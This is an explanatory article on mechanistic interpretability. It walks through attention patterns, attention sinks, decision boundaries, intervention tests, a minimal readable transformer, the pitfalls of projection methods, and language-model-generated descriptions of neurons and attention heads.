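# Automatically describing attention patterns and decision boundaries in transformers

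## Attention patterns, decision boundaries and what a description of them must do

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, reads a sequence of text and predicts how it continues. Training adjusts its weights, often billions of numbers, until its predictions are good, but nobody writes down the procedure they carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure. They often start by directly inspecting which parts of the text a component draws on and where the model's answer switches from one option to another. A person can sometimes write down the algorithm from this evidence. In automatic description, a program or a second language model does this instead, producing a sentence, a rule or a piece of code. The model under study is called the subject model, and a language model that writes the description is called the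 explainer model.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), a paper about a browser tool that teaches interpretability to non-experts. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers.

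A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each adds its output to the vector at every position in the text. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but that every layer reads from and adds to.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head lets a position gather information from other positions. In the usual language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward layer handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language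 Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this step, in which each hidden unit detects a pattern in the vector and adds a stored vector when the pattern is present.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token.

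### Where a head attends and what it writes

For every pair of positions, a head computes a weight that says how much position *i* takes from position *j*:

```
a(i,j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d)     (sum over all m ≤ i)
```

Here q_i is the query, a short vector that the head computes from the residual stream at position *i*, and k_j is the key, which it computes from the stream at position *j*. Each has *d* entries. The dot product q_i · k_j is large when the query and key point the same way. Exponentiating and dividing by the sum is the softmax again, which makes the weights in each row positive and makes them sum to one. The full table of weights for one head and one input is called the attention pattern or attention map.

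The table uses invented numbers to show the row for "down" in the four tokens "The cat sat down". The head's queries and keys have four entries, so √d is 2, and the four dot products are 6, 0, 2 and 0.

| Token | q · k | Divided by 2 | exp | Weight | Effect on the score of "quietly" | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
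| sat | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 5 | 0.55 |
| down | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials add up to about 24.8, and dividing each by that total gives the attention weights. An attention map would show "down" attending overwhelmingly to "The". But a head's effect also depends on what it writes into the stream when it attends to a token, which is controlled by a separate set of parameters. The last two columns include this effect, assuming that attending fully to "The" would raise the score of "quietly" as the next token by 0.1, while attending fully to "sat" would raise it by 5. In that case "sat", with 11% of the attention, supplies almost seven-eighths of the head's contribution to that score.

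The weights that produce queries and keys form the query-key part of the head, and the weights that determine what it writes form the output-value part. Elhage and colleagues show that the two parts are separable, and they offer a thought experiment in which a model is run once to store every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns frozen. In a transformer made only of attention layers, the output scores on the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

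Attention maps don't show the consequences of this split. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that attend from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep", and then raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". This makes the correct phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what the head writes depends only on "keep". In deeper layers, the stream at a given position may also hold information that earlier heads brought in from other positions, so a head attending to the position of "cat" may be collecting information about a different word.

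Researchers have argued for years over whether attention weights explain a prediction at all. Ferrando and colleagues describe a partial fix, which is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it scales. The last column of the table shows roughly this product.

The large weight on "The" is typical of real maps. Each row has to add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to collect. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares this to a budget that has to be spent. In most trained models, this attention goes to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured the effect in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject. On sentences from Wikipedia, 57% of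 all attention went to the first token, and for some heads over 97% did. They treated this attention as uninformative and left it out of their analysis.

Sinks are common but avoidable. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that one of their standard models sent 46.7% of its attention to the first token. When they added a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output towards zero, the share fell to 4.8%. This fits the budget explanation, because a gated head has another way to contribute nothing.

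A head without a gate can get nearly the same result by attending to a token for which it writes very little. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined such a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker that opens the text. The vector it passes on is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the opening marker, so by default the head barely changes the residual stream. A reader who relied on the attention map alone would therefore greatly overestimate the opening marker's effect.

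### Decision regions and decision boundaries

Attention patterns concern the route that information takes through the model. A decision boundary concerns the end of the route, where one answer beats another. The decision region of an answer is the set of inputs for which that answer gets the highest probability. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs for which at least two answers tie for the highest probability:

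```
boundary = { x : p_m(x) = p_n(x) ≥ p_o(x)
             for some answers m ≠ n and every other answer o }
```

An input where two answers are equally likely is on a boundary only if no other answer is more likely. If "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 5% and "maybe" has 90%, the input is well inside the "maybe" region.

The simplest decision boundary is a straight line in a plane. Suppose the final internal state has just two numbers, h₁ (horizontal) and h₂ (vertical), and the vocabulary has just two tokens, "yes" with score 2h₁ + h₂ and "no" with score h₁ + 3h₂ − 1. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the two probabilities are equal exactly where the scores are equal, which is the line h₁ − 2h₂ + 1 = 0. This line crosses the vertical axis at ½ and has a slope of ½. States below it yield "yes" and states above it yield "no". With a third token there are three such lines,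 one for each pair of tokens. Each is a boundary only where its two tokens both outscore the third, and together these boundaries divide the plane into regions with straight sides. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so their boundaries are flat surfaces instead of lines, but the equation has the same form. Liang and colleagues write it as (w_m − w_n)h + (b_m − b_n) = 0, where w and b are the weights and the constant that produce each token's score.

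That boundary is drawn in the space of internal states, where it is straight because only one linear step remains. In the space of inputs, the same boundary can bend and fold, since every layer stands between the input and the answer. Prompts also change by whole tokens, so an exact tie between answers may never occur, and in practice one looks for two neighbouring prompts that get different answers. A user of the model would want to know the boundary in input space, because it separates the prompts that get one answer from those that get another. The boundary among internal states explains the last step precisely, but explaining how the model reached that state requires going back to the attention heads.

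Longer answers make this much harder. If the answer is a whole passage, every possible passage has its own region. Liang and colleagues calculate that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, has about 10^169,790 regions.

### One behaviour in three forms

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is simple enough to describe in full, at least as regards where it attends. In a sentence: this head picks out an apostrophe when one has just appeared and is otherwise idle. As a rule: IF the previous token is an apostrophe, THEN attend to the previous token, ELSE attend to the first token. As code:

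```python
def attends_to(tokens, i):
    if i > 0 and tokens[i - 1] == "'":
        return i - 1
    return 0
```

The sentence is the quickest to read and suggests what the head might be for. But it is vague, since "just appeared" could mean one token ago or three, and "idle" doesn't specify where the attention goes.

A program can match a rule's condition against text, so one can list every place in a million tokens where the condition holds and count how often the head behaves as the rule predicts. A rule can also cover what a head writes, which the apostrophe rule leaves out. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a Canadian city earlier in the text, followed by "speaks", makes "English" more likely.

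Code can be run on any text to predict the head's attention at every position, including in cases the programmer never considered, so researchers can compare the whole predicted map with the real one. They can also use the code as a surrogate for the head and test whether the model still works. Some researchers write such programs in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. However, code can be precise and still be wrong. The function above treats only the straight apostrophe as an apostrophe, so if the head also responds to the curly one, the code is wrong about a case that the sentence left vague.

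### Fitting behaviour and surviving an intervention

A description fits if its predictions agree with the model's recorded behaviour. This is a weak test, because many descriptions can fit the same records. The goal is faithfulness, the degree to which a description matches what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. Researchers usually test faithfulness with an intervention, in which they change a value inside the model and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

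Attention sinks in GPT-2, for example, can be described as "heads attend to whatever word comes first" or "heads attend to the first position", and both descriptions fit any collection of ordinary attention maps equally well. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, distinguished between them by intervening on the model. Using 300 short texts (film reviews, school mathematics problems and computer code), they measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each text paid to position 1, averaged over the heads in layers 4 to 11. The average was 56.3% without intervention and 56.1% when they erased the vector for the first word. It fell to 1.7% when they left the word alone and replaced the signal that marks position 1 with the signal for position 2. These results support the description in terms of position. They also traced the sink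 to particular weights, but noted that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these parts, so a description that is faithful to one model can be false of another.

The crudest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, to see how the model's behavior changes. Ablation is easy to do, but its results are hard to interpret because a component's output carries many things at once. Later layers may also never have seen a string of zeros there in training, so the damage can come from the unfamiliar input. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because in some models backup heads take over when the usual heads fail. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a study in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect.

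Activation patching, which is more selective, replaces an internal value with the value from a run on a different input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, one runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. Then one runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one value with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so any change in the answer must come from the difference in landmark. The test can only locate information that differs between the two prompts. To find where the model represents the language, one would patch from an Italian version of the same sentence.

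The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a value from a correct run into an incorrect one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the original value was necessary. The results can differ, for example when a later component requires signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone then does not fix the answer, but breaking A alone ruins it. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone fixes the answer, and breaking A alone does no visible harm. A sentence such as "head A finds the landmark" is therefore ambiguous until someone states which test it is supposed to pass.

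Lincroft and colleagues distinguish what a model represents, which can be found by reading an internal state, from what it uses, which can be found by changing that state. In their example, they translated the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" (of "Eiffel Tower") directly into vocabulary, and "France" came first and "Paris" only third. But when they patched that state into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

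### Why researchers want to automate the reading

All of this takes an expert's time. Ferrando and colleagues point out that even with good tools, somebody has to design the prompts and their altered counterparts, then inspect the results and use knowledge of the domain to pick out the relevant components. Features are directions in a model's internal activity that stand for recognisable properties of the text. People usually interpret them by looking through examples until they notice what the examples have in common, a method Friedman and colleagues call subjective and time-consuming.

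GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for a single sentence. Barbero and colleagues count 1,024 heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model, 5,120 in the middle one and 16,128 in the largest. In the largest, about 78% of the heads place at least 0.8 of their attention on the first token on average, so somebody looking through the maps would mostly see sinks. Reading the weights directly is no easier. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a table of every token's effect on every other through one head's output-value part has roughly 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues could look up any entry in such tables for their one-layer models, but still concluded that there was far too much for a person to hold in mind without some way of summarising it.

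## A transformer small enough to read by eye

*Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) describes a transformer small enough to read whole, an alternative to summarising a model that is too big to read. Its internal vectors have only two entries, so each can be plotted as a point on a plane. Mahajne and Moldwin trained the model and then worked out its algorithm from the plots. An automatic method would have to do the same.

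### The task and the model

The input is a sequence of tokens, each either a whole number from 0 to 10 or the symbol "+". The token after a "+" must be the most recent even number, so "5 3 8 7 +" continues with 8. Any token can follow a number. In the training data, "+" follows a number 30% of the time and each of the eleven numbers about 6% of the time, so the best guess after a number is always "+".

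The model has one layer, with one attention head and one feed-forward layer, and fewer than 300 weights. It takes at most eight tokens at a time, and training took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. Mahajne and Moldwin measured how often the model's top prediction after a "+" was wrong. On held-out data this error fell from about 90%, roughly what guessing among 12 tokens would give, to nearly zero.

### One input from start to finish

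The worked example is the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, with positions numbered from 0 to 7. The correct next token is 6.

The model stores one vector for each of the 12 tokens and one for each of the eight positions. It adds each token's vector to the vector for its position, which gives 96 possible points, of which the example uses eight. On the plot of token vectors, the even numbers are spaced out along the top, the odd numbers are bunched in the centre, and "+" is far from both. The position vectors are arranged vertically in order, from position 0 at the bottom to position 7 at the top. They are small compared with the distances between the groups, so adding them turns each token into a short column of eight points and keeps the groups separate. None of this structure exists before training. The "+" moves away from the numbers within the first few thousand of 20,000 training steps, and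 the split between odd and even settles between steps 5,000 and 10,000.

Three small matrices then turn each point into a query, a key and a value. The value is the vector that the head passes on when it attends to that position. Mahajne and Moldwin plotted all 96 queries and 96 keys on the same axes. The "+" queries form a tight line, well away from the number queries. The keys of the even numbers are closest to that line, and the keys of the odd numbers are far from it. For each even number, the keys for later positions are closer to the line.

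The formula for the attention score explains how one dot product can pick out the *most recent even* number. A key is a matrix W_K times the sum of a token vector x and a position vector p, so the score splits into two parts:

```
q · k_j  =  q · (W_K x_j)  +  q · (W_K p_j)
            which token        which position
```

For a "+" query, the token part is high for even numbers, and the position part rises towards the end of the sequence. The paper shows these scores only as colours, so the table uses invented numbers that follow the same pattern. The table gives the row for the final "+". The weights come from dividing the totals by √2 and applying the softmax.

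| Position | Token | Token part | Position part | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |
| 2 | + | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 15 | 55 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 6 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0.00 |
| 7 | + | 0 | 35 | 35 | 0.00 |

The only score close to the 6's is that of the 4 just before it. The rule holds everywhere only if an even number's lead over the other tokens outweighs up to seven steps of position, and the token parts of the even numbers differ by less than one step. If the token part for 4 were 46 instead of 40, the 4 at position 3 would score 61 and draw most of the attention. A program could quickly check both conditions for all 96 keys, but they are easy to miss by eye.

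In the real model, the final "+" has its highest score at the 6, and the "+" at position 2 has its highest score at the 4 that starts the sequence. The softmax gives these positions nearly all the weight, so the head passes each "+" almost a copy of the correct number's value vector.

The model adds this vector to the point where the "+" started. The rest of the computation, from the feed-forward layer to the final scores, depends only on the resulting point, so Mahajne and Moldwin computed the prediction at every point of the plane and coloured each point by the most likely token. In the upper half, that token is "+" and no number stands out. The lower half consists of six zones, one for each even number, in which that number is almost certain. Every "+" is in the lower half before attention, but its starting point can't depend on the earlier tokens. The head's vector moves the final "+"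 into the zone for 6 and the earlier one into the zone for 4. The numbers in the sequence end up in the upper half, where the prediction is "+".

The edges of the zone for 6 are the decision boundary that determines the answer. They can curve because the feed-forward layer still has to act on the point, unlike the boundaries in the space of final internal states, which are straight.

### The algorithm and the plots behind it

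Mahajne and Moldwin sum up the computation in five steps, each of which rests on particular plots.

| Step | Plots that support it |
|---|---|
| Turn each token and its position into a point | Scatter plot of the 96 embeddings, with even numbers, odd numbers and "+" in separate regions |
| Detect the "+" | Joint plot of queries and keys, with the "+" queries apart from the rest |
| Retrieve the last even number | Dot product of a single "+" query with every point of the plane, and a heat map of the scores between "+" queries and all keys |
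| Pass on that number's value vector | Attention map for the example, and scatter plots of the values and of the head's output |
| Push the "+" into the zone for that number | Map of the winning token across the plane, with an arrow for each shift |

Written as code, the same reading takes a few lines:

```python
def next_token(tokens):
    window = tokens[-8:]
    if window[-1] != "+":
        return "+"
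    for token in reversed(window[:-1]):
        if token in (0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10):
            return token
```

The line that cuts the input to eight tokens comes from the model's design, not from a plot. It matters because after "8 1 3 5 7 9 1 3 +" the model can no longer attend to the 8. The map of winning tokens supports returning "+" after a number. The loop gets the right answer by scanning backwards, whereas the head scores all positions at once. If the window contains no even number, the function returns nothing, but the model still predicts a token.

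### Judgements that the plots do not settle

The paper doesn't state several of the decisions that led from the plots to the five steps. One was to treat the even numbers as a single group. On the plot of token vectors, the odd numbers form a tight cluster but the even numbers are spread out, so a clustering program might put the odd numbers in one group and each even number in its own. It would do better to group tokens by the scores that their keys get from "+" queries, which it can compute from the coordinates. That should yield the set {0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10} without any knowledge of the task. Naming the set "even numbers" requires knowledge of arithmetic, and if the tokens were arbitrary symbols, the set would have no such name.

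A reader also has to decide which differences to ignore. The spread of each token into eight points is distracting when looking for groups, but the model relies on it to choose the latest even number. The gap between the queries and the keys never matters. In *AttentionViz*, a paper about a tool that draws joint query-key plots for larger models, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's scores equally, so the attention weights stay the same. All the keys could be shifted together past the "+" queries until the odd numbers were closer than the even ones, and the model would behave exactly as before. The attention weights depend on how far each key lies in the direction of the query, which the dot-product plots show but closeness on the joint plot doesn't. A program could account for this automatically, because it follows from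 the attention formula.

To test whether other differences matter, a program could move all the odd numbers to their average position, rerun the model and see whether anything changes. But it would need to know how much change to tolerate, which depends on what the model is for and can't be worked out from the coordinates. For example, the program can discard everything the model does after a number if only the answer after a "+" counts, but not if the full probabilities count.

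The same knowledge guided the choice of what to plot. The main heat map of scores covers only "+" queries, which make up 12 of the 144 pairs of query and key tokens. In the worked example, six of the eight rows of the attention map are for numbers, and the five steps include almost nothing about where attention goes in those rows. Here a program might make the same choice from the geometry alone, since "+" is the isolated point and the predictions near it are almost certain.

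The steps of the explanation mostly follow the order of the computation, which a program can determine from the model's design. Dividing the computation into steps is harder. "Find the even numbers, then take the last" and "go back until you reach an even number" both describe the same sum of two terms. Detecting the "+" also involves more than one event, because the "+" has a distinctive query and starts in the half of the plane that holds the even-number zones. The paper explains that half of the plane before the value vectors, although the model uses the value vectors first. This order depends on a judgement that readers will understand the values more easily once they know where the points need to go.

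Mahajne and Moldwin also chose to claim near-complete interpretability only for the embeddings and the attention. The feed-forward layer contains more than half of the weights and expands each point into 32 hidden units, so its computation is no longer two-dimensional. They describe this layer only by mapping its results. A program could draw the same map, but someone would still have to decide whether it explains the layer well enough.

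They had written the rule themselves, and this guided all of these choices. They knew to look for even numbers before they saw a plot. A person or program examining a model trained on unknown data would start with much less information.

### How strong the evidence is

The low error rate shows that the model follows the rule, but not how it does so. The evidence for the five-step account is that the plots are consistent with each other and with the worked example. Mahajne and Moldwin report no interventions. An easy one would be to swap the position parts of the keys between the neighbouring 4 and 6 in the example. If the model finds the latest even number as they describe, its answer should change from 6 to 4. They also trained only one model from one random seed, and acknowledge that a more robust analysis would compare several.

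The two researchers don't propose a way to automate the reading, though they used AI for much of the work on the paper. A coding agent wrote nearly all the code, including the code for the plots, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the first draft, which the researchers then thoroughly rewrote. They checked the interpretations themselves, but it isn't clear whether a person or a language model first read the algorithm off the plots.

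They expect two dimensions to be too few for more complex conditional rules, let alone for language. With more layers and heads, the answer would no longer come from a single push towards a zone. They suggest that similar plots might help with larger models if one first reduces the number of dimensions, but studies of such projections give little reason for optimism.

### Why projection breaks the method

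Each query and key in GPT-2 small has 64 entries, and each internal state in LLaMa-7B, an early open model from Meta, has 4,096. Plotting every pair of LLaMa's entries would take about 8.4 million plots, and a group that is separate only when many entries are considered together might not appear in any of them. Researchers therefore reduce the points to two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points vary most. UMAP and t-SNE arrange the points so that near neighbours stay close together, and the axes of their plots have no fixed meaning.

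Yeh and colleagues used all three to draw the joint query-key plot for GPT-2, BERT (an early Google language model) and a vision transformer. Some heads in BERT produced spirals, which reflected attention to the next token. But distance in such a plot is only a proxy for the dot product. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect match. One of the experts they interviewed asked how to know whether to trust what the plot showed.

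In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that t-SNE can plot perfectly separated clusters from data whose clusters are barely separated. The method depends only on differences between squared distances, so adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and found that in practice it often absorbs outliers into a cluster. Both failures would make the small model harder to read correctly. The plot could hide the isolated position of "+", which was one of the clearest clues, and could exaggerate the gap between even and odd keys. The retrieval works only if that gap is large enough to outweigh position.

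Repeated UMAP runs on the same data can also give different pictures. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, found that on one dataset the number of visible clusters changed between runs with identical settings. Repeating the run does not reliably expose false structure, because on points drawn from a single featureless cloud, 1,000 runs gave almost the same picture, with dense and sparse patches that reflected only noise.

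PCA is steadier, but it requires many decisions before plotting anything. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) applied it to GPT-2 and LLaMa in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. They left the first token out of most plots because its vector is so long that it hides the structure of the rest. To compare layers, they also scaled all vectors to the same length and averaged them over texts or positions. To show the effect of position, they kept six dimensions, which required 15 plots. They found broad patterns, for example that attention heads and feed-forward layers write into different regions of the space, but these are not enough to write out an algorithm, which is possible for the "+" task.

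PCA also ranks directions by how much the points vary, and a model may depend on a direction in which they vary little. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested for this in small transformers trained to match brackets. They projected the queries and keys using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and ran the models on the projected versions. When the projection kept only four dimensions, the models made nearly the same predictions as before on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original models were still almost always right, but the projected versions often gave different answers. The projection had preserved coarse features, such as whether a bracket was nested at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the models needed for new arrangements.

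The same thing happened in somewhat larger models that predict computer code. Friedman and colleagues took one head, which appeared to copy words from earlier in the text, and cut its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16. On repeated words, the altered model's predictions matched the original's only 75% of the time in Java, the language it was trained on, and as little as 61% of the time in programming languages it had not seen.

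## Attention heads described in prose by a language model

A plot helps only someone who can see the structure in it. Researchers can instead give a language model examples of text on which a component is active and ask what the examples have in common. Most automatic descriptions of model components use some version of this approach.

### Explain, simulate, score

The template dates from 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. A neuron is a hidden unit in a feed-forward layer that produces a single number, its activation, at each token. GPT-4 first reads passages with the activation marked beside every token and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week". It then gets only this explanation and some text, and predicts the activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between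 the predicted and real activations.

More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. People also wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. OpenAI pointed out that these explanations describe what activates a neuron but not what effect the neuron has. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make a capital letter more likely, or it might help count sentences.

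The procedure depends on having one number per token. A neuron has 100 activations on a 100-token passage, and each can be written next to its token. On the same passage, an attention head produces 5,050 weights, one for each token paired with itself or an earlier token, and it also writes a vector at every position. A simulator would have to predict all the weights, and for many heads it could score well by predicting only an attention sink.

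### From a neuron back to its heads

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) avoided this by recording only whether a head helps to activate a particular neuron on each prompt. They chose neurons whose effect is easy to state. Each of these "next-token neurons" makes one particular token, such as "go", more likely when it is active.

To find these neurons, they took the dot product of each neuron's output weights with every token's vector and kept the neurons with the largest maximum dot product. In GPT-2 Large, they kept the top 40 in each of the last five layers. They then ran 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, through the model and selected the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. A program trimmed each passage from the start for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation. This reduced a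 news article about a new ballpark to "while baseball stadiums can come and".

The next step was to trace which heads had excited the neuron. A head's output and a neuron's input weights are vectors of the same length, so their dot product measures the head's direct contribution:

```
attribution(head, neuron) = (head's output) · (neuron's input weights)
```

A head counts as active on a prompt if its attribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Neo and colleagues kept the heads that were active on between a quarter and three quarters of a neuron's prompts, so that each head had both active and inactive prompts to compare. They gave GPT-4 both groups and the token that the neuron promotes, and GPT-4 described how the active prompts differed from the inactive ones.

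For one head linked to an "as" neuron, the active prompts ended in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", and the inactive ones in "such as" and "so long as". GPT-4 described the active prompts as phrases that indicate an approximate time, a possible range, or a comparison with a certain speed or level. Neo and colleagues summarise the same head by the grammatical pattern "as [adjective] as". A prompt ending in "as sweet as" fits the grammatical description, but it fits GPT-4's only if sweetness counts as a level. Other descriptions are more precise, such as those for two heads linked to a "number" neuron, one for rankings ("peaked at number one") and the other for identification numbers ("passport number").

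To test a description, the researchers collected ten new prompts that strongly excited the neuron. GPT-4 saw only the description and judged whether the head would be active on each prompt. The score is

```
score = ½ × ( TP / (TP + FP)  +  TN / (TN + FN) )
```

where TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong "active" answers, and TN and FN are the numbers of right and wrong "inactive" answers. The formula therefore averages how often GPT-4 is right when it answers "active" and how often it is right when it answers "inactive". (The paper calls these the true positive and true negative rates, which normally mean something else.) Suppose GPT-4 calls four prompts active and is right about three, and calls six inactive and is right about four. The score is then ½ × (0.75 + 0.67) = 0.71. Random guessing would average 0.5.

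The table gives the mean scores for five subject models: three versions of GPT-2 and two models from Pythia, an open family of research models. For the baseline in the last row, Neo and colleagues applied the same procedure to randomly chosen neurons.

| Subject model | Neurons | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | next-token | 0.650 |
| GPT-2 Medium | next-token | 0.610 |
| GPT-2 Large | next-token | 0.575 |
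| Pythia 160M | next-token | 0.621 |
| Pythia 1.4B | next-token | 0.574 |
| GPT-2 Large | random | 0.558 |

Several heads scored highly, but the averages are not far above chance, and they fall as the models get larger. In GPT-2 Large, choosing next-token neurons improved on the baseline by only 0.017. The difference is statistically significant, but a typical description would be of little use for predicting what the head does.

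When Neo and colleagues also ablated individual heads, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head was active than on the others. The drops were small, possibly because backup heads compensated. The difference supports the tracing of heads to neurons, but it is weak evidence for GPT-4's explanations, since a head could matter on exactly those prompts for a reason other than the one GPT-4 gave.

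GPT-4 misdescribed one class of heads, which were active only when a prompt repeated a phrase that the neuron's token had followed earlier in the prompt. In one such prompt, the words "huge amounts of money to go there" appear twice. These heads resemble induction heads, a well-known type that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. GPT-4 wrote instead that the active prompts had a more complex context or contained several ideas. In other cases it pointed to the prompts' greater length, which was often a side effect of the trimming. Each prompt repeated a different phrase, so the prompts shared a pattern of repetition but no words or subject.

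The method describes the contexts in which a head's output matters for one neuron, but not where the head attends. GPT-4 received no attention map, which would have helped here because induction heads typically produce a diagonal stripe in one.

### What followed

Both projects have ended, and few researchers have continued the work on attention heads. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists 16 studies that describe parts of language models, and only two, including Neo and colleagues', concern attention heads. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, most researchers moved on to features found by sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to re-express a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a very large set. Some tests now have the simulator predict only whether a feature will be active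 on a text, and others change the feature and check its effect on the output. OpenAI had hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses as a researcher would, and later agents do run their own experiments.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe features partly through the attention heads that trigger them. For each earlier token, they multiply the attention it receives by the effect of the head's output on the feature, much as in the "quietly" example. They then hide the tokens that contribute little and show the explainer model the rest. They note that an explainer model shown whole passages with highlighted activations often produces descriptions as empty as "variety of words on variety of topics".

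### Reading a head's function from its weights

The other study of heads in the survey does not need to run the subject model at all. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, start from the table of every token's effect on every other through a head's output-value part, which Elhage and colleagues had found too large to take in. Their method, MAPS, computes the table as

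```
M = E · W_VO · U
```

where E holds the input vectors of the vocabulary, W_VO is the head's output-value matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. A program then looks up pairs of tokens that express a known relation. For "country to capital", the pairs include France and Paris, and Egypt and Cairo. In most models a pair counts if the second token is among the ten highest entries in the first token's row. The relation score is the share of pairs that count, and Elhelo and Geva say that a head implements a relation if its score reaches 15%.

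They scored 20 relations in six models, including first letters, past tenses and translations into French. To check the scores, they ran Llama-3.1 8B on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded what each head wrote. For most relations, these outputs correlated with the relation scores at about 0.7 or higher, but for "word to last letter" the correlation was only 0.36 when the head attended as usual. They also removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation. In Pythia 12B, this reduced accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to zero, whereas removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on the control tasks, which required other relations, hardly changed.

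Since these scores can only reveal relations that somebody has thought to list, Elhelo and Geva also used GPT-4o to describe heads. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, a program found the 30 tokens whose vectors the head's output-value matrix enlarges most and listed the five strongest outputs for each token. GPT-4o identified a pattern in these lists for 62% of the heads. One head, for example, maps a unit of time to a longer one, such as day to month and month to year. In a study with human judges, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern was present.

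The human study tested whether GPT-4o had read its list correctly, which is easier than describing the head correctly. Only the relation scores were tested by intervention. MAPS also leaves out the query-key part, so it can't show when a head uses the mapping it stores. For example, a head that maps "France" to "Paris" may seldom attend to a country.

### Attention maps as images

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treat each attention map as a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels and use a vision model to sort the images. The maps come from StarCoder2, a family of open code models, as it fills gaps in real Java files. Java's strict grammar lets a program find thousands of comparable gaps, such as a missing variable name or closing bracket.

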